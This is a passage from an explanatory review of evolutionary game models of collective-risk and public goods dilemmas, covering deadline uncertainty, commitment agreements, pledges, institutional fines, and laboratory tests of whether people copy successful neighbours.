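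The payoffs here are new calculations. With a fixed end, always-2 and always-4 are equally good for a group. An uncertain end halves the value of always-2, because the group needs ten rounds to reach the target and the game lasts that long less than half the time. Groups of always-4 and reciprocal players reach the target by round 6, before any game can stop, so the uncertainty doesn't reduce their payoffs.

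### Two problems in the preprint

To calculate how often groups succeed in the model, the preprint multiplies the time spent in each uniform population by that population's chance of reaching the target. It sets this chance at 1 for always-2, always-4 and reciprocal players in every version of the game. For compensators, it uses the chance that the game reaches round 10.

The rules do not give always-2 a success chance of 1. Six players who contribute 2 units each per round need exactly ten rounds to reach the target, just as the compensators do, so with a random end their chance should be 0.44 or 0.41. The journal article's methods are in a supplement, and its main text does not make clear whether the published success rates use the corrected value. The mistake should not affect which strategies spread, because the payoffs that determine copying in the preprint come from simulated games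 with the laboratory's random endings.

The preprint also assumes that always-2 players contribute exactly the fair share of 20 units in every game and always-4 players contribute more. But always-4 players have each paid exactly 20 units when they reach the target in round 5, and always-2 players pay less than 20 if the game stops early.

The other problem concerns compensators whose companions have paid exactly 10 units. Under the stated rule they pay 4, but the preprint also describes reciprocal players as their exact opposite, and reciprocal players pay 4 at exactly 10. By that description, compensators must pay nothing. The case matters because five players contribute exactly 10 when each pays 2, as everyone does in the first round unless they play always-0 or always-4.

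If compensators skip a round when the others have paid exactly 10, a group of them has only 108 units after round 10 and reaches the target in round 11. The preprint says that compensators succeed only if the game lasts more than ten rounds, which is consistent with this version of the rule but not with the stated one.

The model's main result, which the preprint reports is that compensators can take over from always-2 players under high uncertainty, fits it too. Suppose one compensator joins five always-2 players in a game that can end at random from round 6.

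- If compensators pay at exactly 10, this one pays 4 units in every round after the first. It can expect 3.8 units, compared with 12.5 for its companions, so nobody has a reason to copy it.
- If compensators skip at exactly 10, this one pays 2 units in the first round and nothing afterwards. The others reach the target without it in round 12, if the game lasts that long. It can expect 12.8 units, compared with 9.7 for a player in a group made up entirely of always-2 players.

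So the simulations probably used the rule under which compensators skip, and the calculations below assume it.

### Why an uncertain deadline leads to a cycle

With a fixed end, always-2 is stable, because a defector makes the group fail and can expect 4 units instead of 20.

With a random end from round 6, the same defector does better than the five remaining always-2 players. Those five reach 120 units in round 12. The game lasts that long about a quarter of the time, and the defector then keeps all 40 units. If the game stops earlier, the group fails, but a full group of always-2 players would usually have failed too. The defector's expected payoff is 13.4 units, compared with 9.7 for a player in a group where all six play always-2. Uncertainty therefore makes always-2 less valuable, and defecting from it is no longer certain to be punished.

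The table shows the takeovers the preprint reports for this version of the game. The payoffs in the last column are for a newcomer in a group with five members of the existing population.

| Population | What its members expect among themselves | Newcomer | What the newcomer expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always-2 | 9.7 | Always-0 | 13.4 |
| Always-2 | 9.7 | Compensator | 12.8 |
| Always-0 | 4 | Reciprocal | 3.8 |
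| Reciprocal | 18 | Compensator | 31.2 |
| Compensator | 7.7 | Always-0 | 13.4 |

Reciprocal players can replace always-0 players because they lose little when they are alone among them. A reciprocal player in such a group pays 2 units, sees that the others have paid too little and stops. It ends up with 3.8 units on average, only 0.2 less than an always-0 player. If enough reciprocal players accumulate by chance for six of them to meet in one group, each keeps 18 units. Always-0 players can't exploit them, because a single one in the group makes the other five stop after the first round.

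Compensators can exploit reciprocal players, however, by free riding when the others are generous. A compensator that sees five reciprocal players paying 20 units a round between them pays nothing. Each reciprocal player keeps paying because the other four still pay 16 units between them, which is enough to sustain its own payments. The group reaches the target in round 7, when the compensator still has 38 units and the reciprocal players have 14 each.

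Compensators do badly together because they all pay in the same round and then all wait. A group of them needs 11 rounds to reach the target, and the game lasts that long only about a third of the time, so players who pay nothing can replace them. This completes the loop from always-0 to reciprocal players to compensators and back, and under high uncertainty no strategy can resist all the others.

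In the first step of the cycle, a lone reciprocal player takes over a population of defectors with a probability of about 2.06 per cent, barely above the 2 per cent benchmark. This step does not depend on the deadline, because reciprocal players either stop after round 1 or finish in round 6. It should therefore also occur with a fixed end, but the preprint lists always-0 as safe from newcomers in that case.

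Sampling error may explain this difference. The team estimated each payoff from 1,000 simulated games. A defector in a failed group ends up with 40 units a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, so an average over 1,000 games is typically off by about 0.4 units. This error is twice the difference in payoff between a defector and a lone reciprocal player.

### How much reciprocity gains

Solving the five-state chain gives the size of the shift. The figures are approximate new calculations using the preprint's β of 0.003.

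| Share of time in each population | Fixed end | Random end from round 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always-0 | 26% | 29% |
| Always-2 | 34% | 24% |
| Always-4 | 4% | 7% |
| Compensator | 25% | 26% |
| Reciprocal | 11% | 14% |

In this calculation, as in the team's report, always-2 players become less common and reciprocal players more common. But the reciprocal players' gain is small, and they remain less common than always-2 players even under high uncertainty, whereas the journal article reports that they prevail among the strategies that contribute. Differences between the published rules and the simulation code could explain this discrepancy, as the case of exactly 10 units shows.

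The shares are so even because selection is weak. With β at zero, the population would spend 20 per cent of its time in each state. Weak selection also justifies the rare-mutation limit in this model, since it does little to keep the population in a mixture of strategies. Simulations in the preprint confirm that the shares stay about the same until the mutation rate exceeds 1 per cent.

The chain's predictions also depend on how often groups of always-2 players succeed. If they always succeed, the model predicts success about 49 per cent of the time with a fixed end and 54 per cent with a random end from round 6. This resembles the team's finding that uncertainty makes little difference. If they succeed only when the game reaches round 10, the prediction for a random end falls to about 40 per cent. The model then predicts that uncertainty reduces success, as the counts of 8 in 12 and 7 in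 15 suggest it might.

### How good is the fit?

The model reproduces several trends in the data, but this is a weaker test than it seems because the team chose the strategies after looking at how people had behaved. The presence of reciprocal players in the model is therefore not a prediction. The model could still have been wrong about how the proportion of each type of player changes with uncertainty, and it matches the direction of the change for reciprocal players and for people who pay exactly the fair share.

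Among groups that succeed, the calculation above has about 78 per cent of players contributing exactly 20 units with a fixed end and 43 per cent with a random end from round 6. In the laboratory, the shares were 44 and 19 per cent. The drop is similar, but the model produces far too many equal contributors, partly because everyone in a group plays the same strategy when the population is uniform. Mutation makes strategies vary within groups. With a mutation rate of 1 per cent, the preprint's simulations closely match the contributions with a fixed end but exaggerate the inequality under both random endings.

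The selection intensity β is also a free choice, set to 0.003 in the preprint and 0.004 in the journal article. The team says that the results stay qualitatively the same over a broad range of values, which is reassuring about the trends. But the team did not estimate β from the data, and neither version reports a measure of fit for comparing this model with others. Many models would reproduce the trends, since there are three versions of the game and the trends mostly run in one direction.

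The model differs most from the experiment in how players arrive at their strategies. In the model, strategies spread because people see over many games who does better. The participants played once, with strangers, and the experimenters never told them what anyone else had earned. If copying explains their behaviour, they must have copied others before the experiment, in situations where they did not know how much time they had, and the experiment provides no evidence about that. People who simply thought about the die, without copying anyone, would also have paid early.

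Fernández Domingos and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were all university students in Brussels and that social learning is only one of several possible approaches. They also say that strategies that specify a choice for each step of the game would allow closer comparisons with individual players but would need more detailed data. Their dataset is public, so researchers can check whether a different set of strategies would fit the 41 groups as well as these five.

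## Commitment: signals, agreements, pledges and sanctions

Players cannot make binding promises in Santos and Pacheco's 2011 model or in the ten-round simulations of 2012. Those who give late commit themselves in a sense, and an early contribution can prompt others to give, but nobody can announce a plan, sign an agreement or fine anyone.

Later models add costly signals, agreements with compensation, and fines. Laboratory experiments have mostly tested something weaker, pledges that players are free to break.

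### Signals that call for a quorum

*Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum* (Pacheco, Vasconcelos, Santos and Skyrms, 2015) models groups that only sometimes need to act together. Each member sees whether action is needed and either sends a costly signal or stays silent. Everyone then sees whether most members signaled and decides whether to contribute. If action is needed and at least M members contribute, the group's contributions are multiplied by ten and shared equally. Otherwise contributors get nothing back. The game has no risk r, because success brings a gain instead of preventing a loss.

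A strategy consists of four yes-or-no choices: whether to signal when action is needed, whether to signal when it is not, whether to contribute if the majority signals, and whether to contribute if the majority is silent. This gives the 16 strategies mentioned earlier. The signal has no meaning under the rules, so any meaning has to evolve.

Two signalling systems evolve. In one, which works like an alarm, players signal when action is needed and contribute if the majority signals. It becomes common if a signal costs less than half as much as a contribution. In the other, players signal when no action is needed, and silence means that it is. This system costs less if the group usually needs to act, because players then rarely signal.

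The alarm system is better at getting cooperation started. Suppose that groups of nine need five contributors, action is needed in 80 per cent of games, a contribution costs 0.3 units and a signal costs 0.06. In a population that never signals or contributes, a newcomer with the alarm system loses only 0.048 units per game, the average cost of its signals, because it contributes only if most of the group signals too. A newcomer that treats silence as a call to act contributes alone every time and loses about 0.31. (These costs are new calculations.) Of the strategies that are common in this example, only the alarm system can take over a population that never acts. The alarm system doesn't stay dominant, because the population cycles between the two systems and a strategy that never signals.

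Signalling becomes more common as the threshold M rises, whereas in the one-shot game without signals a higher threshold makes cooperation harder to start. In larger groups, signalling evolves only when the threshold is a larger fraction of the group size.

However, a signal is not a promise, so a player could send one and then keep the money. Keeping it is not profitable in groups of nine, because the multiplier of ten is larger than the group, and each unit contributed therefore returns 1.11 units to the contributor once the threshold is met. In the collective-risk dilemma, a contribution beyond the threshold returns nothing, so false signals would be more tempting.

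### Agreements with compensation

*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) studies agreements that are costly to break. Two players meet once. Each can cooperate by paying g to give the other a larger benefit B, or defect by keeping the money. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Before playing, a player can pay ε to propose an agreement to cooperate. Anyone who accepts and then defects pays the proposer compensation δ. If the other player refuses, the two do not play and both get nothing.

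The model has five strategies:

- Proposers offer an agreement and keep it.
- Cooperators accept any agreement and always cooperate, but never propose one.
- Defectors refuse every agreement and always defect.
- Fake committers accept an agreement and then defect.
- Free riders cooperate if somebody else proposes an agreement, and defect otherwise.

The table shows the row player's average payoff for g = 1, B = 2, ε = 0.25 and δ = 4. When two proposers meet, only one of them pays for the proposal, so each pays half on average.

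| | Proposer | Cooperator | Defector | Fake committer | Free rider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposer | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Cooperator | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Defector | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake committer | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free rider | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Han and colleagues ask when a lone proposer is more likely to take over a population of another type than the reverse. In a large population, this is the case if a proposer's payoffs against the two types add up to more than the other type's payoffs against them. Against free riders, for example, the sums are 0.875 + 0.75 for the proposer and 1 + 0 for the free rider, so proposers win. Proposers win against defectors, fake committers and free riders alike if

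ε < 2(B − g)/3 and δ > g + 3ε/4.

The first condition limits free riders, who benefit from the agreement without paying for it. The second deters fake committers. In the example, a proposal can cost at most 0.67 and the compensation must be at least 1.19. If proposers collect the compensation only some of the time, its average value must meet the second condition, so a compensation of 4 would work if they collected it 30 per cent of the time.

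Once compensation is high enough, raising it further makes little difference, but the cost of proposing still matters. Proposers also can't eliminate cooperators, who earn slightly more because they never pay for a proposal. Defectors then exploit the cooperators, and proposers replace the defectors.

Like many of these models, this one assumes that mutations are rare, so it leaves out stable mixtures. Proposers and free riders can form one, since each does better when rare. In a large population, it would consist of 86 per cent proposers and 14 per cent free riders at a proposal cost of 0.25, and 98 per cent of pairs would reach an agreement. Even at a cost of 0.8, which is above the limit, a third of the population would be proposers and 56 per cent of pairs would cooperate. Free riders may therefore do less damage than the condition suggests. (These are new calculations.)

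Han and colleagues compare agreements with costly punishment, in which players pay to fine defectors without any prior agreement. When the cost of proposing an agreement, ε, is low (about 0.05), punishers need a fine of about 14 to reach the same level of cooperation. When ε is high, punishment works better because it also penalizes free riders. Proposers can solve this problem by insisting that the other player share the cost, which raises the limit on ε from 2(B − g)/3 to 2(B − g) and lowers the required compensation to g + ε/4.

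### What an agreement adds when there is a risk

The same reasoning applies to the two-player collective-risk dilemma described earlier, in which each player has 40 euros and the pair needs 40. (The results are new calculations, which assume that players who cannot agree pay nothing and that a disaster does not touch the compensation.)

At 90 per cent risk, proposers can afford to pay up to about 10.70 euros for a proposal. If it costs less than about 9.30, they need no compensation to prevail over fake committers. Players who break the agreement make the pair fail and can expect to keep 4 euros instead of 20, so they are already punished by the expected loss. At 60 per cent risk, they can expect to keep 16 euros instead of 20, so the punishment is much weaker. A proposal can then cost at most 2.67 euros, and if it costs 2 euros, the compensation must be at least 3.50.

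When the risk is high, an agreement mainly has to assure each of the two players that the other will contribute. Enforcement matters more at intermediate risks. At a risk of 50 per cent or below, the pair gains nothing on average by reaching the target, so an agreement is not worth paying for.

### How many must sign

In groups, some members may sign an agreement while others refuse. *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*, by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, models proposers who decide how many commitments they require, including their own, before they contribute. Many treaties also need a minimum number of members to enter into force, such as 55 parties for the Kyoto Protocol and 11 countries for the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

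The game is a linear public goods game like the one at the start, with no target or risk of loss. Each of the N players can contribute g, and everyone, including those who refused to sign, gets an equal share of m times the total. Because m is smaller than N, a player always earns more by not contributing. Proposers share the cost ε, contribute if at least F members commit, and otherwise refuse to play.

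Comparing proposers with defectors means adding up their payoffs over all possible groups. If the agreement goes ahead, everyone gets the same share of the pool, but proposers pay g in each of the N − F + 1 kinds of group that contain between F and N proposers. In return, they gain mg from the group that contains only proposers, which no defector can join. Proposers can therefore prevail only if

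m > N − F + 1.

Proposers have to demand more signatures when the multiplier is lower. Those who contribute even if nobody else signs (F = 1) can never prevail over defectors. The table gives the limits for groups of five with g = 1, including the condition that restrains free riders.

| Multiplier m | Fewest signatures with which proposers can prevail | Highest total cost of proposing |
| --- | --- | --- |
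| 2 | 5 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.28 |

Demanding too many signatures is also a mistake. With a multiplier of 4, three proposers in a group with two defectors still earn 1.4 units each before the cost of proposing, and they would give this up if they insisted on all five signatures. In the simulations, the most successful requirement is often an intermediate number of signatures, and it rises with the cost of proposing. When agreements last for many rounds, proposers also need to be stricter with members who sign but don't contribute.

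In a collective-risk dilemma, a natural requirement for an agreement is that at least M members commit, where M is the threshold. If exactly M commit, each is pivotal and does better by contributing whenever r is greater than c. No one then contributes in vain, but each member would still prefer to be one of those who did not have to sign.

### Institutions that arrange and reward commitment

If a central authority arranges the agreement and charges everyone who joins, players can no longer free ride on the cost of proposing it. *Centralized versus Personalized Commitments and Their Influence on Cooperation in Group Interactions*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues, compares this with agreements that players propose themselves. In groups of five with a multiplier of 3, a requirement of four signatures and a total cost of 0.5, the population consists of proposers 42 per cent of the time when players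 arrange agreements themselves. With a central authority, 97 per cent of the time it consists of players who join and keep their word.

The authority could also use money to encourage people to join or to keep their word. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) models a two-player game in which an institution spends a budget u per person on rewarding those who keep an agreement or fining those who break it. The two players share the cost ε of taking part. With g = 1, B = 2 and u = 2, players who join and comply can prevail when ε is up to 2 if the institution uses fines, and up to 6 if it uses rewards. Rewards work at higher costs because they give players who join and comply an advantage over those who refuse to join, whom fines don't affect. For the same reason, spending part of the budget on a reward for joining helps most when the rest goes on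 fines.

This advantage of rewards is expensive. With a budget of 2, the institution pays every compliant player 2 units per game, but cooperation creates only 1 unit per player. With fines, if everyone complies, the institution pays only for the ability to impose them. Han assumes that a unit spent on rewards affects a player as much as a unit spent on fines, and acknowledges that rewards may cost institutions more when most people comply.

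### Local and global fines

Of these models, only the one in *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) is a collective-risk dilemma. It adds punishers to Santos and Pacheco's cooperators and defectors. Punishers contribute like cooperators and also pay a tax of 0.03 towards an institution that fines each defector 0.3. Players have an endowment of 1, a contribution costs 0.1, and three out of four group members must contribute.

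A global institution fines defectors in every group, but only if at least 25 of the 100 people in the population are punishers. A local institution fines defectors in its own group if at least one of the four members is a punisher. The table shows the average share of groups that reach the threshold.

| Risk | Global institution | Local institutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 50% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

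Fines matter little at 50 per cent risk because most groups succeed without them. At 20 per cent risk, cooperation cannot survive on its own, because the pivotal-player formula gives a minimum risk of about 23 per cent for groups of four that need three contributors.

The global institution fails at low risk because it cannot keep enough punishers. When there are enough, defectors lose more to fines than they save by not contributing, and they disappear. Ordinary cooperators then earn 0.03 more than punishers and gradually replace them. Once fewer than 25 punishers are left, all fines stop and defectors return.

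Local institutions instead weaken gradually as punishers become rare, because some groups still contain one. In a new calculation for a large population, a defector's expected fine exceeds the 0.1 saved by defecting once about 13 per cent of people are punishers, roughly half the share that the global institution needs. The population therefore settles into a mixture of many cooperators and enough punishers to keep defectors out.

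Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that many small institutions are better than a single global one, particularly when people see little risk. But their local institutions are cheap, since one punisher's tax of 0.03 pays for fines of 0.3 on up to three defectors. Each group also faces its own disaster, as in Santos and Pacheco's model, so the objection to treating climate change as a regional problem applies to their model too.

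### Pledges nobody has to keep

Experiments have tested only some of these predictions. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts discuss two public goods experiments. In 1994, Xiao-Ping Chen and Samuel Komorita found that contributions were high when groups could make binding agreements and low when the agreements were not binding. In 2013, Todd Cherry and David McEvoy had players who joined an agreement pay a deposit, which they got back only if they contributed, and found that a large enough deposit led to significant contributions. Both results fit the prediction that breaking an agreement has to be costly. But arranging the agreement was free in both experiments, so they could not test the model's main prediction, that cooperation collapses when arranging an agreement costs too much. Neither experiment compared local and global fines.

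Evidence on pledges comes closer to the collective-risk dilemma. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, had 240 students in Magdeburg play the 2008 game at 50 per cent risk. A computer made the contributions in the first three rounds. In half of the groups, it contributed 2 euros a round for each player. In the other half, it contributed 4 euros a round for three players and nothing for the others, leaving those three with 28 euros each and the others with 40.

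In some groups of each kind, players announced after round 3 how much they planned to contribute in the rest of the game, and again after round 7 for the last three rounds. They were free to break these pledges.

| | Groups that reached the target without pledges | With pledges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The evidence from Tavoni and colleagues is weaker than their conclusion that communication increases success dramatically. Across both kinds of group, 13 of 20 succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without. An exact test gives a probability of about 0.11 for a difference at least this large in either direction if pledges had no effect.

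If pledges do help, they probably do so by helping players coordinate, since the incentive to contribute was small. With equal wealth, a player who paid 2 euros in each remaining round would keep 20 euros if the group succeeded, compared with an expected 17 if everyone stopped paying. With unequal wealth, the poorer players would get 14 euros on average either way, so they gained from contributing only if the richer players paid more.

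In the successful unequal groups, the rich did pay more, and rich and poor players each contributed about 20 euros in total, including the computer's payments. In the groups that failed, the rich contributed an average of 12.83 euros and the poor 18.17. In round 4, the first that players controlled, rich players were already giving 3.17 euros in successful groups and only 2.06 in failed ones.

Players largely kept their pledges. In the last three rounds, groups with equal wealth pledged 29.60 euros on average and paid 30, and those with unequal wealth pledged 32.60 and paid 31.80. Members of successful groups also kept closer to their pledges than members of failing groups. This does not show that keeping pledges causes success, because players in a group that can no longer reach the target gain nothing by continuing to pay.

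In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, groups that faced an uncertain threshold failed to avoid catastrophe despite their pledges, because the uncertainty made free riding more profitable for each player whatever the others did. Pledges can help people coordinate on an outcome that each wants to keep to, but they do not remove the incentive to free ride.

McEvoy, Haller and Blanco (2022), in *The Role of Non-Binding Pledges in Social Dilemmas with Mitigation and Adaptation*, tested pledges in a game in which players always earn more by free riding. Groups of four played ten rounds, and each player had 10 tokens per round. Each token spent on mitigation lowered every member's risk of losing 20 tokens by 2.5 percentage points, which was worth 2 tokens to the group but only half a token to the player who spent it. In some groups, players could also spend tokens on adaptation, which reduced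 only their own loss. Twelve groups played each of the four versions of the game, with or without adaptation and with or without pledges.

| First period | Tokens for mitigation without pledges | With pledges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mitigation only | 6.69 | 7.42 |
| Mitigation and adaptation | 5.44 | 7.31 |

Only the second difference is statistically significant. Players also spent less on adaptation with pledges (1.40 tokens) than without them (2.77). McEvoy and colleagues suggest that a pledge makes people expect a lower risk, so protecting themselves seems less worthwhile.

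The effect did not last, and averaged over all ten periods, pledges made no significant difference in either version. About four in five players kept their first pledge, but the gap between pledges and payments later widened, and players pledged less when they expected others to break their word. They still gave more when the others pledged more, so they did not ignore the pledges.

The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but pledges may work better in a game with a target, where one broken promise can cost everyone their money. *(Un)Trustworthy pledges and cooperation in social dilemmas* (Goeschl and Soldà, 2024) describes the earlier evidence on whether pledges increase cooperation as inconclusive.

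### Letting a program play

People can also commit themselves by handing their decisions to a computer program that they cannot overrule during the game. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) tested this in groups of six at 90 per cent risk. When players chose one of five programs, which followed the five strategies in the model of an uncertain deadline, 13 of 15 groups reached the target. When players set the rules of their own program, seven of eight groups did. In the control groups from the earlier experiment, where people played for themselves, eight of 12 did. Overall, 20 of the 23 groups that delegated succeeded, but their advantage over the control groups could still be due to chance (exact test, p ≈ 0.20). With three people and three programs per group, 11 of 16 groups succeeded,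 about the same as without programs. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation commits people by stopping them from abandoning their plan when they are tempted or feel betrayed. Having to plan ahead may be enough, however. In a study they cite, people were fairer when a machine acted for them, but just as fair when they only had to state in advance what they would do in every situation. Most participants in the delegation experiment said they would rather play for themselves next time.

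## Do the models describe what people do?

A model can correctly predict how people behave and still be wrong about why. People may contribute more at higher risk because they copy others who do better, because they learn from their own results, or because they can see what they stand to lose. These explanations lead to similar outcomes, so researchers need to test separately whether people copy. The closest test comes from experiments in which people play the prisoner's dilemma for many rounds and see what their neighbours earn.

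### Measuring how people switch

*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) analysed a game that 400 biology students played in 2003 and 2004. Each group of 16 occupied a virtual four-by-four grid whose edges joined up, so that everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, students chose to cooperate with all four neighbours or defect against all four. Two cooperators earned 30 cents each from each other, and two defectors earned 10 cents each. A defector earned 40 cents from a cooperator, who got nothing. After every round, students saw what each neighbour had done and earned, which they would need to know to copy one another.

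The simplest copying rule, "imitate the best", is to do whatever the highest earner among oneself and one's neighbours has just done. The share of choices that fitted this rule rose from 62 per cent at first to about 85 per cent by the end.

The team also fitted the Fermi rule, comparing each student with the best-paid neighbour who had made the other choice. With payoffs in euros, the selection intensity β was 1.2, so a student had a 77 per cent chance of switching to the choice of a neighbour who had earned a euro more. If payoffs are measured in units of 1.60 euros, the most anyone could earn in a round, β is about 1.9. This lies between the values in the models, which are 5 for Santos and Pacheco and 0.12 for Fernández Domingos and colleagues when payoffs are measured in endowments.

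The Fermi rule treats cooperators and defectors alike, but the students who cooperated behaved differently from those who defected. In separate fits, a cooperator had a 53 per cent chance of switching when their best-paid defecting neighbour had earned the same amount as they had, and a defector had a 31 per cent chance when their best-paid cooperating neighbour had.

When a student and all four neighbours had made the same choice, there was nobody different to copy, but defectors still switched 25 per cent of the time and cooperators 28 per cent. The figure for cooperators is less certain because it comes from only 45 cases, compared with 1,400 for defectors. Traulsen and colleagues treat this spontaneous switching as the equivalent of mutation.

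### A mutation rate of one in four

This rate is far higher than the models assume.

| | Mutation rate |
| --- | --- |
| Spontaneous switching in the laboratory | 25–28% |
| Santos and Pacheco's model | 1% |
| Where the small-mutation limit works for 50 people, if strategies cannot coexist | well below 0.5% |
| Where it works for 50 people in the six-person game at 90% risk | below 0.00005% |

Mutation at this rate would change the predictions of Santos and Pacheco's model. With μ = 0.25, groups of six that need three contributors and a very large population, the coordination barrier disappears. The population settles at about 60 per cent cooperators when the risk is 90 per cent and at about 44 per cent when it is 10 per cent. Without mutation, the corresponding shares are 72 per cent (if the population starts above the barrier) and zero. Risk would therefore matter much less than the model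 suggests. (These are new calculations.)

When mutations are rare, cooperation in the public goods game requires that players can choose not to take part. At moderate mutation rates, cooperation can be common even when everyone has to play, according to a summary on EvoLudo, a website about evolutionary games.

However, one in four is probably too high an estimate of random change. A student surrounded by cooperators may defect on purpose, because that earns the most in the next round, and a defector surrounded by defectors may cooperate, hoping that others will follow. Switching to cooperation also cost a student only 40 cents a round, whereas a country that changes its climate policy risks much more.

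Spontaneous switching also affects predictions about networks. In simulations without it, cooperators on a grid can form clusters and protect each other from defectors. In the experiment, 15 groups kept the same neighbours throughout, while ten got new ones every round. Cooperation started at about 70 per cent in both sets of groups and declined in much the same way. In a commentary on the study, *The Future of Social Experimenting* (2010), Helbing and Yu conclude that spontaneous switching prevents neighbourhoods from supporting cooperation for as long as experiments can last. Santos and Pacheco's finding that networks help cooperation in the collective-risk dilemma also comes from a model in which neighbours copy each other, so it may have the same problem.

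### Is it copying at all?

With only two options, a choice can match that of the best-paid neighbour by chance. Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, tested for this with 169 volunteers on a 13-by-13 grid, each with eight neighbours. More than 70 per cent of choices fitted the rule of imitating the best-paid neighbour. They then kept each person's sequence of choices but shuffled people's positions on the grid a thousand times, so any remaining match was accidental. The shuffled choices fitted the rule about as often as the real ones. In questionnaires afterwards, nobody claimed to have copied the best-paid neighbour.

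Grujić and colleagues found another pattern, which they call moody conditional cooperation and which does not depend on payoffs. People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. People who had just defected paid little attention to their neighbours, or were slightly less likely to cooperate when more neighbours did.

Grujić then worked with Traulsen, Milinski and others to reanalyse the 400 students' choices. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) points out that the best-paid neighbour was almost always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason looked like an imitator. In the shuffling test, there were still slightly more matches than chance would produce, and this time the difference was significant. Students were also more likely to switch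 when the payoff gap was larger. But the moody pattern appeared in these data too.

*A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (2014), which Traulsen and Milinski also co-wrote, combined three such experiments. It found no significant evidence that players imitate the best or use pairwise comparison, the rule in most of the collective-risk models. All three experiments supported moody conditional cooperation.

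These studies inferred copying from how people switched. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, instead varied whether people could copy success. They had 144 people play 50 rounds on four-by-four grids. Players in five sessions saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, while those in the other four saw only the choices.

Cooperation fell from about 50 to about 30 per cent whether or not earnings were visible, but people reacted more strongly to the payoff gap when they could see it. In the fitted regression, a gap of 10 points (out of a possible 24 per round) raised the odds of switching by about 90 per cent when earnings were visible and about 30 per cent when they were not.

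This is the best evidence that other people's success affects choices. It also suggests that estimates of β partly measure something else, since about two fifths of the effect remained when people could not see others' earnings. The payoff gap partly reflects how many neighbours cooperated, which people could see in both versions.

The regression has a weakness too, because it treats about 7,000 choices as independent although they come from 144 people in nine sessions. A similar regression showed significantly less cooperation when earnings were visible, but a comparison of each participant's cooperation rate showed no significant difference. Grujić and Lenaerts also concede that people may have reacted emotionally to seeing others earn more, without deciding to imitate them.

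Copying therefore seems to be part of what people do, but not the main part. None of these experiments used a collective-risk game, in which a player's contribution can decide whether the whole group keeps its money.

### Groups that play only once

In the collective-risk models, people copy each other between games, but participants in most of the experiments played only one game. In the 2008 experiment, the 2020 experiment with an uncertain deadline and the 540-student study *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, participants also never learned what people in other groups earned.

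The players therefore could not compare contributors in successful groups with defectors in failing ones, which is the comparison that spreads cooperation in the models. They could compare themselves only with members of their own group, and copying the highest earners there would have lowered contributions. Instead, in most groups of the 540-student study, other players made up for the low givers, who kept their own contributions low whatever the others did.

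Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, had groups play the ten-round game three times in a row at 90 per cent risk. Fifteen groups had six members and fifteen had 18, and the target was proportional to group size. Another fifteen groups of 18 were divided into six "countries" of three people, each with a representative who decided how much to pay.

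Of the 45 groups, 40 per cent reached the target in the first game, 56 per cent in the second and 67 per cent in the third. Players who gave at least their fair share increased their contributions from game to game, while the low givers did not. The low givers earned more in every game, and their advantage grew.

Copying better-paid group members would produce the opposite result. The finding also differs from the model of late giving, in which low givers lose their advantage as players gain experience. The experiment does not fully test either idea, because the groups stayed together and played only three games, while the simulations ran for hundreds of generations. Still, people who had seen what failure costs seem to have become more willing to rescue their group, even though free riders benefited the most.

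Selection worked against cooperation when players voted. After the first game, voters kept representatives who had contributed significantly less than the ones they replaced. Representatives who had pledged to be selfish also later contributed less.

### Does group size matter?

The same experiment tests the prediction that cooperation is harder in large groups when the target grows with the group.

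| | Groups of six that reached the target | Groups of 18 that reached the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game 1 | 9 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Game 2 | 9 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Game 3 | 13 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

Groups of six did better than groups of 18 in every game, but Milinski and colleagues found no significant difference in success. If group size had no effect, an exact test gives a probability of about 0.27 for a difference as large as the one in the first game, and about 0.05 for the third. The groups of 18 also failed differently, because generous players made up for low givers less reliably than in groups of six.

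In the prisoner's dilemma, the main difference seems to be between pairs and larger groups. Grujić, Eke and Cabrales had groups of two to five people play the game repeatedly. In pairs, unlike in the larger groups, cooperation rose above 80 per cent after an initial decline.

Group size may matter partly because people in larger groups are less sure what the others will do. *Reducing Strategic Uncertainty Increases Group Protection in Collective Risk Social Dilemmas* (2024) tested this in a repeated game with 400 participants. Some players (beneficiaries) could not protect themselves and depended on others (providers) to pay for collective protection. Players relied on collective protection more often when there was one provider and one beneficiary. Larger groups did equally well when beneficiaries could send money to providers. This suggests that the right institutions can remove much of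 the disadvantage of a larger group, which the basic models attribute to size alone.

### Learning without copying

People can also change their behaviour by repeating what has worked for them, which is called reinforcement learning. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, asked which way of learning could produce moody conditional cooperators. Each simulated player followed the moody rule with their own settings, such as how strongly they responded to cooperative neighbours, and revised those settings in one of several ways.

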